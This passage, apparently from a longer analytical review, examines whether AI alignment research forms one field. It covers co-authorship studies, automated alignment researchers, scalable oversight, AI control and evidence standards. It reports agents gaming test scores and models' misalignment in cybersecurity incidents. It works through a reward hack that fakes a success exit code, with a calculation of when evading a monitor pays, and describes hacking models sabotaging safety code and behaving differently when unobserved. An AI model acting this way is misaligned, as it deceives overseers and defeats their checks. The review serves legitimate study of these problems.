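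The two authors collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They labelled a paper "pure safety" if all its matches came from the safety list, "pure ethics" if all came from the ethics list, and "mixed" otherwise. The two pure groups had 2,874 and 2,959 papers, and only 609 papers were mixed. They labelled authors the same way and looked at who had written papers together, among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

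They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one group. The figure was 73.5 per cent for safety authors and 68.2 per cent for ethics authors. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration between the groups lowers each group's figure but is counted only once in the total. Suppose that, of every 100 collaborations, 47 join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors and 17 join one of each. Safety authors then have 47 of their 64 collaborations within the group, or 73 per cent, and ethics authors have 36 of 53, or 68 per cent. Overall, 83 of the 100 collaborations are within a group.

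These figures match the published ones almost exactly, and they leave no share for collaborations with mixed authors. The calculation therefore seems to have omitted mixed authors, who made up 51 per cent of the sample. The headline figure would then describe only the pure authors. The divide among them is substantial, because only about half of their collaborations would have stayed within a group if they had picked one another at random.

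Roytburg and Miller also argue that a few people hold the two groups together. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. But when they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels among authors, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. Most of the concentration therefore has little to do with safety and ethics, and probably reflects the large number of co-authors that a few people have. Their measure of distance is better evidence of a divide. Chains of five steps or fewer connect 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are shuffled.

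Joint papers are only one sign of cohesion, and the authors acknowledge that people may use each other's results without writing together. The data also begin in 2020, so they can't show whether the groups were once closer. Safety research grew out of philosophical arguments about superintelligence, and ethics research out of critical theory and the social study of technology. Like some of the disciplines of cognitive science, the two may never have come together.

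The split between safety and ethics research is a divide within alignment only under some definitions of alignment. Roytburg and Miller treat safety and ethics as two tracks of alignment research, whereas Harding and Kirk-Giannini treat alignment as one part of safety. If alignment means only making systems do what their operators intend, much of ethics research belongs to a neighbouring field, and its separation from safety research is little evidence about whether alignment researchers share a problem.

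### Tests that researchers can share

A better test is whether researchers agree on what counts as an adequate solution. For many specific failures they do, at least roughly, and the study of ten failures shows how useful such standards can be.

Chen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do alignment research. They built automated researchers out of Claude Opus 4.8, a language model made by Anthropic, where two of the three authors worked or held fellowships. Five agents at a time worked on one failure. Each agent read the literature, wrote up a training method before seeing any results, and trained a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model on three to five public tests of that failure. The agents could repeat this for up to 48 hours.

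The score on each test was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method had closed:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If training raised a model's rate of honest answers from 40 to 70 per cent, the method closed half of the 60-point gap to 100 per cent. The experimenters combined the tests by a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90, 60 and 40 per cent of the gap on three tests would score the cube root of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4, which is 0.6. A method that made no progress on one test would score zero overall, however well it did on the others. The experimenters also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

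For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the experimenters chose for more testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they nearly always worked in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers, with up to eight hours each, contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea for all seven. The experimenters say the contest was unequal, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

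For the question of a shared problem, it matters more that the methods could be compared at all. To compare them, researchers didn't have to agree on why models deceive people or on how to define alignment. A model does badly on the jailbreak tests if it gives users what they want, and on the reward-hacking tests if it doesn't. A researcher who defines alignment as following intentions and one who defines it as avoiding harm would explain these failures differently, but both can accept them as failures.

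The tests are still only stand-ins for the failures. When the agents worked against just one test, their methods did not carry over to others. The experimenters caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent reran the same method to get a higher score by chance, and in ten it built training data that imitated the test. Even with several tests and a hidden one, a high score shows only that a method reduced the behaviour someone thought to measure. Anthropic adds that some failures may be too rare or too new for any test to exist.

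### Systems that can do more than their overseers

In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, write training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours, the stronger model reached an alignment score of 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This resembles the situation that many alignment researchers worry about most, where people must oversee systems more capable than themselves. But the score covered only the same ten failures, and it came from the auditing tool that the training data was written to satisfy.

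Researchers now use "scalable oversight" for a harder problem than the cleaning robot posed. People could recognise the robot's mistakes but lacked the time to check everything. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses the term for aligning models that are smarter than people. People may be unable to recognise such a model's mistakes even when they examine them.

One proposal is *debate*, in which one AI system gives an answer, a second challenges it, and a person judges whether the first defended it successfully. Researchers test such methods using *sandwiching*. Suppose a model knows more medicine than a first-year student but less than a doctor. The student uses debate or some other method to try to get reliable answers from the model, and the doctor marks the answers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on a related problem,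 how to train a strong model when only a weaker one supervises it.

Sandwiching gives researchers a clear standard of success as long as an expert, such as a doctor, can check the answers. They hope that a method which works there will also work where no expert exists and nobody can check the answers. Engineers also extrapolate from tests when they load a model of a bridge before loading the bridge itself. But a capable AI system, unlike the load on a bridge, might behave differently when it detects that nobody is checking it.

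Researchers also disagree about what evidence would be enough to show that an AI system is safe. Many of the researchers Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe think that observing a model's behaviour will not be enough and that people must understand its internal workings. Dalrymple and his colleagues want mathematical guarantees of safety, which behavioural tests cannot provide either.

Testing can miss serious problems even in current systems. In September 2026, after its models had been involved in several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company knew to test for this behaviour directly only after the failure had happened. One of the tests it has since added is a hacking exercise with a flawed set-up, so a model can't solve it without going outside the permitted limits.

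Biologists can say what an explanation of the turtle's shell must account for before anyone has found one. Alignment researchers can do much the same for sycophancy or prompt injection, so they fully share a problem in those cases. For systems that surpass their overseers, they can state a goal, such as honesty when nobody can check, but they can't yet agree on an observation that would show they had achieved it.

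### How joint agendas present the problem to other disciplines

International agendas tend to get around the disagreement by listing research that everyone can support. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to work on *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which sets out their points of broad agreement. It sorts research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and intervening once systems are in use. It was meant to include the terms and topics that participants from universities, companies and civil society suggested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) followed in August 2026, with contributors from India's technology ministry, the EU AI Office and Shanghai AI Lab, among others. People can agree that a topic deserves research without agreeing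 on what would count as solving it.

UK AISI's fund goes further in trying to recruit other disciplines. UK AISI's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (July 2025) put the fund at over £15 million, and the fund's first round eventually awarded over £27 million. UK AISI reports that it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and that the 60 successful projects cover fields such as mathematics, economics and cognitive science.

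The fund's agenda names two challenges. *AI control* is the problem of stopping systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even if they attempt them. *AI alignment* is the problem of designing systems that don't attempt such actions. The two have different standards of success, so if a filter stops a system's attempt to sabotage a power station, control has worked but alignment has failed. The agenda also defines alignment differently from the fund's website. The assistant that secretly changed the landlord's letter was misaligned by the website's definition, because it did not act as he intended, but not by the agenda's, because it threatened no one's security.

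The agenda then restates the challenges as separate questions for each discipline. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* asks economists to find incentives that lead "strategic AI agents to desirable equilibria". In an equilibrium, no agent could do better by changing only its own behaviour. An economist can start work on this without learning how to train a neural network. But the question assumes that AI systems act strategically, much as the question about social tipping points assumed that an economy can tip like an ice sheet. A machine-learning researcher who thinks models misbehave because they learned the wrong lesson from their training examples, rather than because of their incentives, may have little use for the economist's answer.

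UK AISI advises readers to click ahead to their own areas rather than read the agenda from start to finish. This saves applicants time, but it encourages multidisciplinary work more than interdisciplinary work. Some of the questions do depend on one another in the way that holds a problem agenda together. Debate, for instance, works only if a person can tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one. If a psychologist found out when people fail to do this, a computer scientist might have to redesign the method.

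### Why researchers seldom study people

Such a psychologist would have to run experiments on people, and alignment researchers do this less often than they think they should. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, and interviewed 17 of them, about research that collects data directly from people, such as interviews, experiments and fieldwork. Technical, governance and sociotechnical researchers (those who study AI as part of a social system) all valued such research more than they practised it.

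The groups also gave similar severity ratings to the four risks the survey described, which included human extinction and the loss of skills through reliance on AI. They differed more over evidence. Sociotechnical researchers rated studies of people as clearly more useful than alternatives such as automated tests, while technical researchers preferred them by a smaller margin. Technical researchers also reported the least collaboration with other disciplines. Researchers who agree on which risks are serious can therefore still disagree about what would show that those risks had been reduced.

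Some of the doubts about these studies are reasonable. Interviewees pointed out that some experiments are badly designed, and that companies update models faster than anyone can test them on volunteers. Other barriers have little to do with the quality of the evidence. Lack of time had the largest effect (2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4), followed by lack of funding (2.3). One researcher lost a grant and had to abandon a neuroscience study of how people work with AI, which would have cost about $300,000. Another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. A theoretical researcher avoided studying people for fear that colleagues would dismiss the work as "'woman' research".

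Bo and colleagues think funders contribute to the problem by describing grants in technical terms, and cite the Alignment Project as an example. The criticism is only partly fair, since that fund has a research area for cognitive science and has supported projects in it. Their sample is also biased because they recruited mainly through a conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together, so they probably heard less from people in either field who see no need for the other.

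Even so, several technical interviewees were unhappy with the standards of success in their own work. One complained of an obsession with single scores and called a scale from 0 to 100 "totally arbitrary". Another said "the really hard part is actually defining what is a bad output", and that in their own research they had assumed somebody had already done this.

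## Whether AI alignment lacks a shared theory

Alignment researchers often call their field pre-paradigmatic, meaning that it has no agreed theories or methods. Dovetail, a group that works on *agent foundations* (the attempt to define mathematically what an agent is), describes the field this way, but adds in *Pre-paradigmatic* that researchers broadly agree on a cluster of problems that need a paradigm.

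### What the claim means

Kuhn's best-known example of research without a paradigm is the study of electricity in the early eighteenth century. There were almost as many views about electricity as important experimenters, and each writer had to start again from the foundations. Benjamin Franklin's theory changed this, largely because it explained the Leyden jar, a device for storing charge. Dovetail's description is close to Kuhn's view that a theory becomes a paradigm by solving a few problems that researchers already consider pressing. But Kuhn also thought that a paradigm largely determines which problems are legitimate, so any agreement on problems beforehand would be rough. The disputes over how to define alignment suggest that alignment researchers have only this rough agreement.

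People draw different lessons from the claim. Dovetail concludes that researchers need better definitions and describes many of its projects as attempts to find them. Some people want the field to reach a paradigm soon because they doubt that anyone can control very capable systems without one. Others point out that the paradigms Kuhn described gained followers through their results. They think alignment researchers should spend less time explaining their outlooks and more time solving problems that rival camps also consider important.

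One alignment researcher has argued in detail against hurrying to adopt a single paradigm. The researcher argues that such a paradigm could be a theory of something fundamental, such as agency, which people hope would make the solution obvious. But theories like this have taken decades or centuries in other sciences, and a field's first paradigm is often badly suited to the questions that later seem fundamental. If very capable AI may arrive soon, relying on one theory alone would be unwise. Alternatively, researchers could agree on definitions of "AI" and "well-behaved" and all work on the resulting problem, which would give them clear puzzles but possibly the wrong ones. The researcher proposes letting several paradigms coexist, and asking whether a piece of research defines the terms, works out what a definition implies, or tries to solve the problem under some definition. Some readers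 replied that they knew of nobody calling for a single paradigm.

Another alignment researcher objected in a forum reply that the claim is popular only in a small circle, and reported hearing it almost exclusively from effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, and rationalists, an overlapping online community interested in reasoning. (Roytburg and Miller describe effective altruism as a heavy influence on AI safety.) Many other researchers, according to the reply, choose a paradigm and design a safety mechanism within it. The researcher suspects that the label "pre-paradigmatic" survives because it is convenient. Some funders want to support pre-paradigmatic research, which gives the people they fund little reason to move beyond it. Someone who thinks every existing approach is flawed also has an excuse not to read other researchers' papers.

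These motives wouldn't make the claim false, and the objection rests on one person's reading rather than a count. But if people use the label as a reason to ignore each other's results, it contributes to the lack of cohesion it seems to describe. A better test of the claim is what alignment researchers share in practice.

### The rational agent

The oldest candidate for a shared theory comes from economics and decision theory. An *expected utility maximiser* gives every possible outcome a number, its utility. For each action, it multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) calls expected utility maximisation the standard assumption about instrumental rationality (choosing good means to one's ends) in the relevant research on machine learning and AI safety.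 The assumption does not restrict what those ends are.

Some of the best-known arguments in AI alignment assume that a system can rank the outcomes available to it. Suppose a system can go left, where the only possible outcome is A, or right, where it can later choose between B and C. If each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, it will go right in two cases out of three. A common argument extends this idea to conclude that capable AI systems would seek money, computing power or freedom from interference, since all of these keep more outcomes within reach. But if the system has no settled preference between A and the other two outcomes, we can't predict whether it will go left or right.

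*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects expected utility both as a description of people and as a standard of rationality. It suggests that engineers could build tool-like systems whose preferences are locally consistent but don't fit any single utility function. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, also treats the definition of an agent's goals and beliefs as unfinished.

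A milder version of the theory is part of the most common training methods. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. Researchers then fit a reward r to each answer so that the probability of preferring A to B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If answer A's reward is one point higher than answer B's, raters are expected to choose A about 73 per cent of the time. The researchers then train the model to write answers with high rewards. The method treats the raters as if they shared one noisy utility function.

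In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. They judged that 87 per cent used utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly, 82 per cent treated preferences as a substitute for values, and 79 per cent neither defined nor described values at all. These figures suggest a shared theory, but they exaggerate how widely it is shared, because the researchers chose the sample from papers that cited four influential ones, most of them about RLHF or closely related methods. They also had difficulty classifying papers consistently. Pairs of readers agreed 84 per cent of the time, but scored only about 0.37 on a measure that corrects for chance agreement, where 1 is perfect.

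Smart and colleagues seem to go too far when they argue that anyone who adopts this framework must also believe that human values are individual, static and rational. One of the four original papers says that its method fits the model to the preferences of particular people, mostly the company's raters and researchers, and not to human values in general. The paper uses the formula as a tool, which does not require believing that the formula describes what people value.

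Expected utility theory also predicts very little on its own. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, because we can assign a utility of 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else. Calling a model a utility maximiser is a testable claim only if the researcher also specifies which outcomes the model ranks, and how. Many researchers therefore use expected utility as a formal vocabulary, and only some of them also accept it as a theory of how AI systems will behave.

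### Deep learning

Most experimental alignment research concerns large neural networks, the descendants of the connectionists' models. Studies that retrain models to make them more honest or harder to trick depend on this technology. Researchers in agent foundations prefer results that don't depend on how a system is built. Smart and colleagues think the technical focus is too narrow because they attribute many harms to companies' choices about design, data and release, which can't be found by studying the network alone.

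People can share a technology without sharing a theory of it. Smart and colleagues cite a critic who considers it mysticism when designers claim not to know how their networks function. Levine says that even engineers often can't understand a model's thinking, except by reading the text it writes while it reasons. Both have a point, because in Marr's terms engineers know the implementation down to every weight but often don't know the algorithm.

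There is also no settled theory of which algorithm a network will learn when several fit its training examples, a question Levine puts to mathematicians. Suppose raters reward a model for answers they believe are true. The policies "say what is true" and "say what the raters believe" earn the same reward whenever the raters are right, and the second earns more when the raters are wrong. Two alignment researchers can run the same training program and disagree about which policy it will produce.

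Deep learning nevertheless gives researchers a shared object to study, which cyberneticists lacked. Two groups that study the same language model can contradict each other, like the earth scientists who measured the same plate. If one group reports that a model has no internal record of whether its statements are true, another can look for one. However, both groups need access to the model, and companies keep the weights of many of their most capable models private.

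### Interpretability and evaluation

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out which algorithms a trained network has learned. Much of their research since about 2022 is based on the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has units, with each concept represented by a pattern spread over many units. In Smolensky's four-unit network, John and Mary similarly both contributed to the same four numbers. Interpretability researchers often train a second network to separate the patterns. They can then strengthen or remove a pattern and see whether the model's behaviour changes. This work assumes that patterns of activity represent things, so these researchers share the broad computational thesis with most cognitive scientists.

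Sharkey (2025) argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that mechanistic interpretability, one part of the field, already has a paradigm. Sharkey describes two waves of research, each with a smaller paradigm, and thinks the second has entered a crisis that may lead to a third. For Kuhn, a crisis occurs when a paradigm keeps failing to solve problems it should be able to solve, so a field without a paradigm can't have a crisis. In a reply to Sharkey, Adam Shai agreed with much of this but regretted that the paradigm came from computational neuroscience, which has found brains very hard to explain.

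*mech interp lacks good paradigms*, from 2024, is more pessimistic. It compares interpretability to using a neuroscientist's methods on a computer chip. In a study published in 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried this on a simulated chip that ran three old video games. They disabled transistors one at a time and found some whose loss stopped only Donkey Kong from working. These transistors did simple operations that the other games happened not to need, but a neuroscientist might have called them "Donkey Kong transistors". The post also describes a hypothetical researcher who finds part of a network that responds both when a gas gets warmer and when two gases mix, and concludes that it represents two unrelated things. Someone who knew physics might see that it represents entropy, which increases in both cases.

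The two posts are more compatible than their titles suggest, because a group can share a paradigm that isn't very good. A poor paradigm may be enough to hold a group together, since people who use the same methods can check and correct one another's results. But it can also isolate them, and one interpretability researcher has complained that colleagues drift towards questions that make sense only within their own paradigm.

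Experimental habits differ across the wider field too. Navaie (2026) coded ten alignment papers for a pilot study in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. All four papers on robustness or *red-teaming* (deliberately trying to make a system fail) reported how the system did in the worst case or under attack, but none of the six on RLHF or interpretability did. Ten papers are far too few to describe a field, but the pattern suggests that alignment has several local experimental traditions rather than a common one.

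### One case of reward hacking

Whether this variety of theories harms cohesion depends on whether people can use results from outside their own theory. Suppose a company trains a language model to write programs and rewards it when its code passes a set of tests. Instead of solving the task, the model adds a line that ends the program with the exit code that signals success, so the tests never run and the model gets the full reward.

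Ines, an alignment researcher, treats the model as an expected utility maximiser that wants reward. She estimates that an honest attempt passes 60 per cent of the time, so if a pass earns 1 point and a fail earns 0, it is worth 0.6 on average. The hack earns 1 point unless a monitor catches it, which costs the model 1 point. If the monitor catches a share q of hacks, the hack is worth

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1) = 1 − 2q.

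This is more than 0.6 as long as q is below 0.2. Ines therefore expects the model to hack when it estimates the chance of getting caught at less than one in five.

Her colleague Tom thinks that training strengthens whatever the model was doing before a reward arrived, and that the model may have no concept of reward. In his view, the model adds the line because doing so has worked before. He expects the wider lessons it learns to depend on the training examples, including their instructions, even if the rewards are the same.

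In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported an experiment that bears on both theories. They gave models information about hacks like this one and trained them on Anthropic coding exercises where those hacks worked. The models learned to hack and also began to misbehave in other situations, for example by trying to sabotage code for safety research. When the researchers changed one line of the training instructions to say that hacking was acceptable, the models still hacked in more than 99 per cent of cases, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

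Tom could have predicted this, because the rewards had stayed the same and only the instructions had changed. Ines could not have derived it from her calculation, but she can use it. If the instructions permit hacking, a model whose goal is to follow instructions will earn as much reward as one whose only goal is reward, so training no longer favours the worse goal. Tom can also use her calculation. If the monitor catches more than a fifth of hacks, honest attempts earn more reward on average than hacks do, and by his theory training should strengthen them.

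They would still disagree about what happens when a model trained with a strict monitor is used without one. Ines expects it to hack again as soon as it can tell nobody is checking. Tom expects it to stay honest, unless its training taught it to look for signs of the monitor. Someone could run that experiment, and both would have to take the result seriously.

Ines and Tom can work like this because they agree that the model was supposed to solve the task and didn't. Levine describes a case where such agreement would be harder to reach. A company wants its recommendation system to benefit users but scores it by how long they stay on the platform, so the system can score well by showing them material that leaves them anxious or addicted. Ines and Tom could not measure how often this system fails until somebody defined "benefit". A dispute about that definition would hinder their cooperation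 more than their dispute about how models learn.

### Proposed standards of evidence

If researchers don't share a theory, common standards of evidence might still let them trust and check one another's findings. Navaie argues that alignment needs stricter standards than most AI research because it has to show that something will not happen. A good average score does little to show this. A system that fails once in every 1,000 uses would have a 37 per cent chance of passing all of 1,000 random tests. Testers would need to run about 3,000 tests to reduce the chance of the system passing them all to 5 per cent. Even then, they would have to assume that the tests resemble real use and that the system doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test.

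Navaie proposes a code with eight principles. Among other things, researchers should publish their plans, data and failed results, make claims no stronger than their evidence, and keep a list of what they don't know. An independent group should try to disprove any major safety claim. The demands rise with the stakes, so someone with an early idea would mainly have to label it as conjecture, while a company that cites research to justify releasing a system would have to meet all eight principles. Researchers could limit dangerous details to vetted outsiders if they publicly record what they are withholding and why.

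The evidence that alignment falls short of these standards is suggestive but thin. In the pilot study of ten papers, nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited an independent replication, audit or attack on its central claim. With so small a sample, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. Navaie alone coded the papers. A separate audit scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each principle. Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every area, but the published averages are 0.75 for RLHF, 1 for both interpretability and robustness, and zero only for red-teaming. Full reporting, which covers failed results and conflicts of interest, and the structured accounting of uncertainty did score zero in every area. Navaie calls the code a proposal that nobody has yet validated.

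Other proposals cover later stages. STREAM, published in 2025, sets out what a report on tests for dangerous capabilities should contain. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers already write safety cases in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Navaie's code covers the earlier research that such documents would cite.

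Common standards could increase cohesion directly, because replication requires people to use one another's work. Navaie suggests that funders spend 5 to 10 per cent of their safety research budgets on attempts to refute prominent claims. Tom could then be paid to test Ines's theory. But researchers can't use a standard for documenting results to decide which results matter. A paper could follow all eight principles and still measure something that half the field considers irrelevant.

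### What a newcomer has to accept

A psychologist who joined cognitive science in 1980 had to accept that people have mental representations, and being able to build a working computer model helped. These expectations kept out strict behaviourists and most followers of James Gibson. They also gave anthropologists, and linguists who studied competence, little reason to join.

Some newcomers to alignment have to accept much less. Levine arranges open problems by branch of mathematics, so that mathematicians with no experience of AI safety can go straight to the problems in their own field. One problem concerns programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. A program called FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will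 cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", then it can prove S. Let S be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If S is provable, each program will find the proof and cooperate, which makes S true. The system can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate.

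One of Levine's open questions is how long the proofs must be when the programs have limited time. A mathematician can work on this without any opinion about human values or the future of AI. But the question has so little connection to the rest of the field that the answer may not affect anyone else's research. Today's language models don't decide whether to cooperate by searching for proofs about each other's code, so a researcher running experiments on them could ignore the answer. The Alignment Project has separate questions for each discipline, and their answers may not affect research in other disciplines either.

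People who study values have to give up more. Suppose two raters prefer the same answer to a question about arranging a funeral, one because it is tactful and the other because it respects a duty to the dead. RLHF records the same choice for both. An anthropologist would be interested in the difference but would have to discard it to supply data in the form RLHF needs. Smart and colleagues found that only 3 per cent of the papers they reviewed described values within the lives of the people who hold them. Cognitive science never attracted many anthropologists, and they could stay away from alignment for a similar reason, since its standard methods have no place for much of what they know.

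Newcomers may also have to accept claims about the future. Someone who thinks AI will never outperform its overseers has little reason to work on overseeing systems that do, even if the mathematics is good. Newcomers also face social barriers. A 2024 ethnography of the AI safety community by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describes, in Navaie's summary, close networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. An outsider without the right contacts may find these harder to acquire than a theory.

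### How each field can break up

Cognitive scientists argued mostly about theory. These disputes were probably not the main reason the disciplines lost contact, perhaps because the two sides usually had to explain the same facts. Connectionists who rejected rules still had to account for children who say "goed", so they kept reading the linguists and psychologists who disagreed with them.

Researchers who disagree about what the problem is can lose that reason to keep reading each other's work. Suppose a new method makes a model match its raters' preferences more closely. An RLHF researcher would count this as progress, while Smart and colleagues might think it further entrenches a narrow idea of what people value. The two sides could agree on every measurement and still have no use for each other's results.

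*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that the word "alignment" hides such conflicts. Choosing between the competing definitions is partly a moral decision, even though they sound like technical specifications. As with the landlord's letter, a system can't always satisfy all of them. The ambiguity may help the field grow, because people with different aims can attend the same conferences and apply to the same funds, but it doesn't make their results relevant to each other.

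Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, rejects the problem altogether. He argues that people's values are not stable or identifiable enough to define alignment, that specific versions of the problem are unsolvable, and that solutions that do seem possible might not prevent harm. He expects much of the danger to come from interactions among many people and machines, even if each machine behaves well on its own. Someone he convinces would have no rival solution to offer and might stop reading alignment research.

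That outcome isn't inevitable, because researchers can also change the problem to include what a critic cares about. Levine already treats cooperation among many people and AI systems as one of three main aims of AI safety, describing it as a property of a whole society. On this point, Levine and Großmann disagree mainly about whether such work belongs to the same field. Biologists often add questions to a problem agenda. Doing so helps hold a field together only if the answers to the new questions affect the old ones, for example if a study of many interacting models showed that a test of one model had missed something.

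Alignment could also lose people as cognitive science lost its computer scientists, without much dispute. Smart and colleagues quote a critic who says financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise". A researcher whose job is to make a company's assistant more helpful may gradually stop needing research on deception or oversight, just as many programmers stopped needing psychology.
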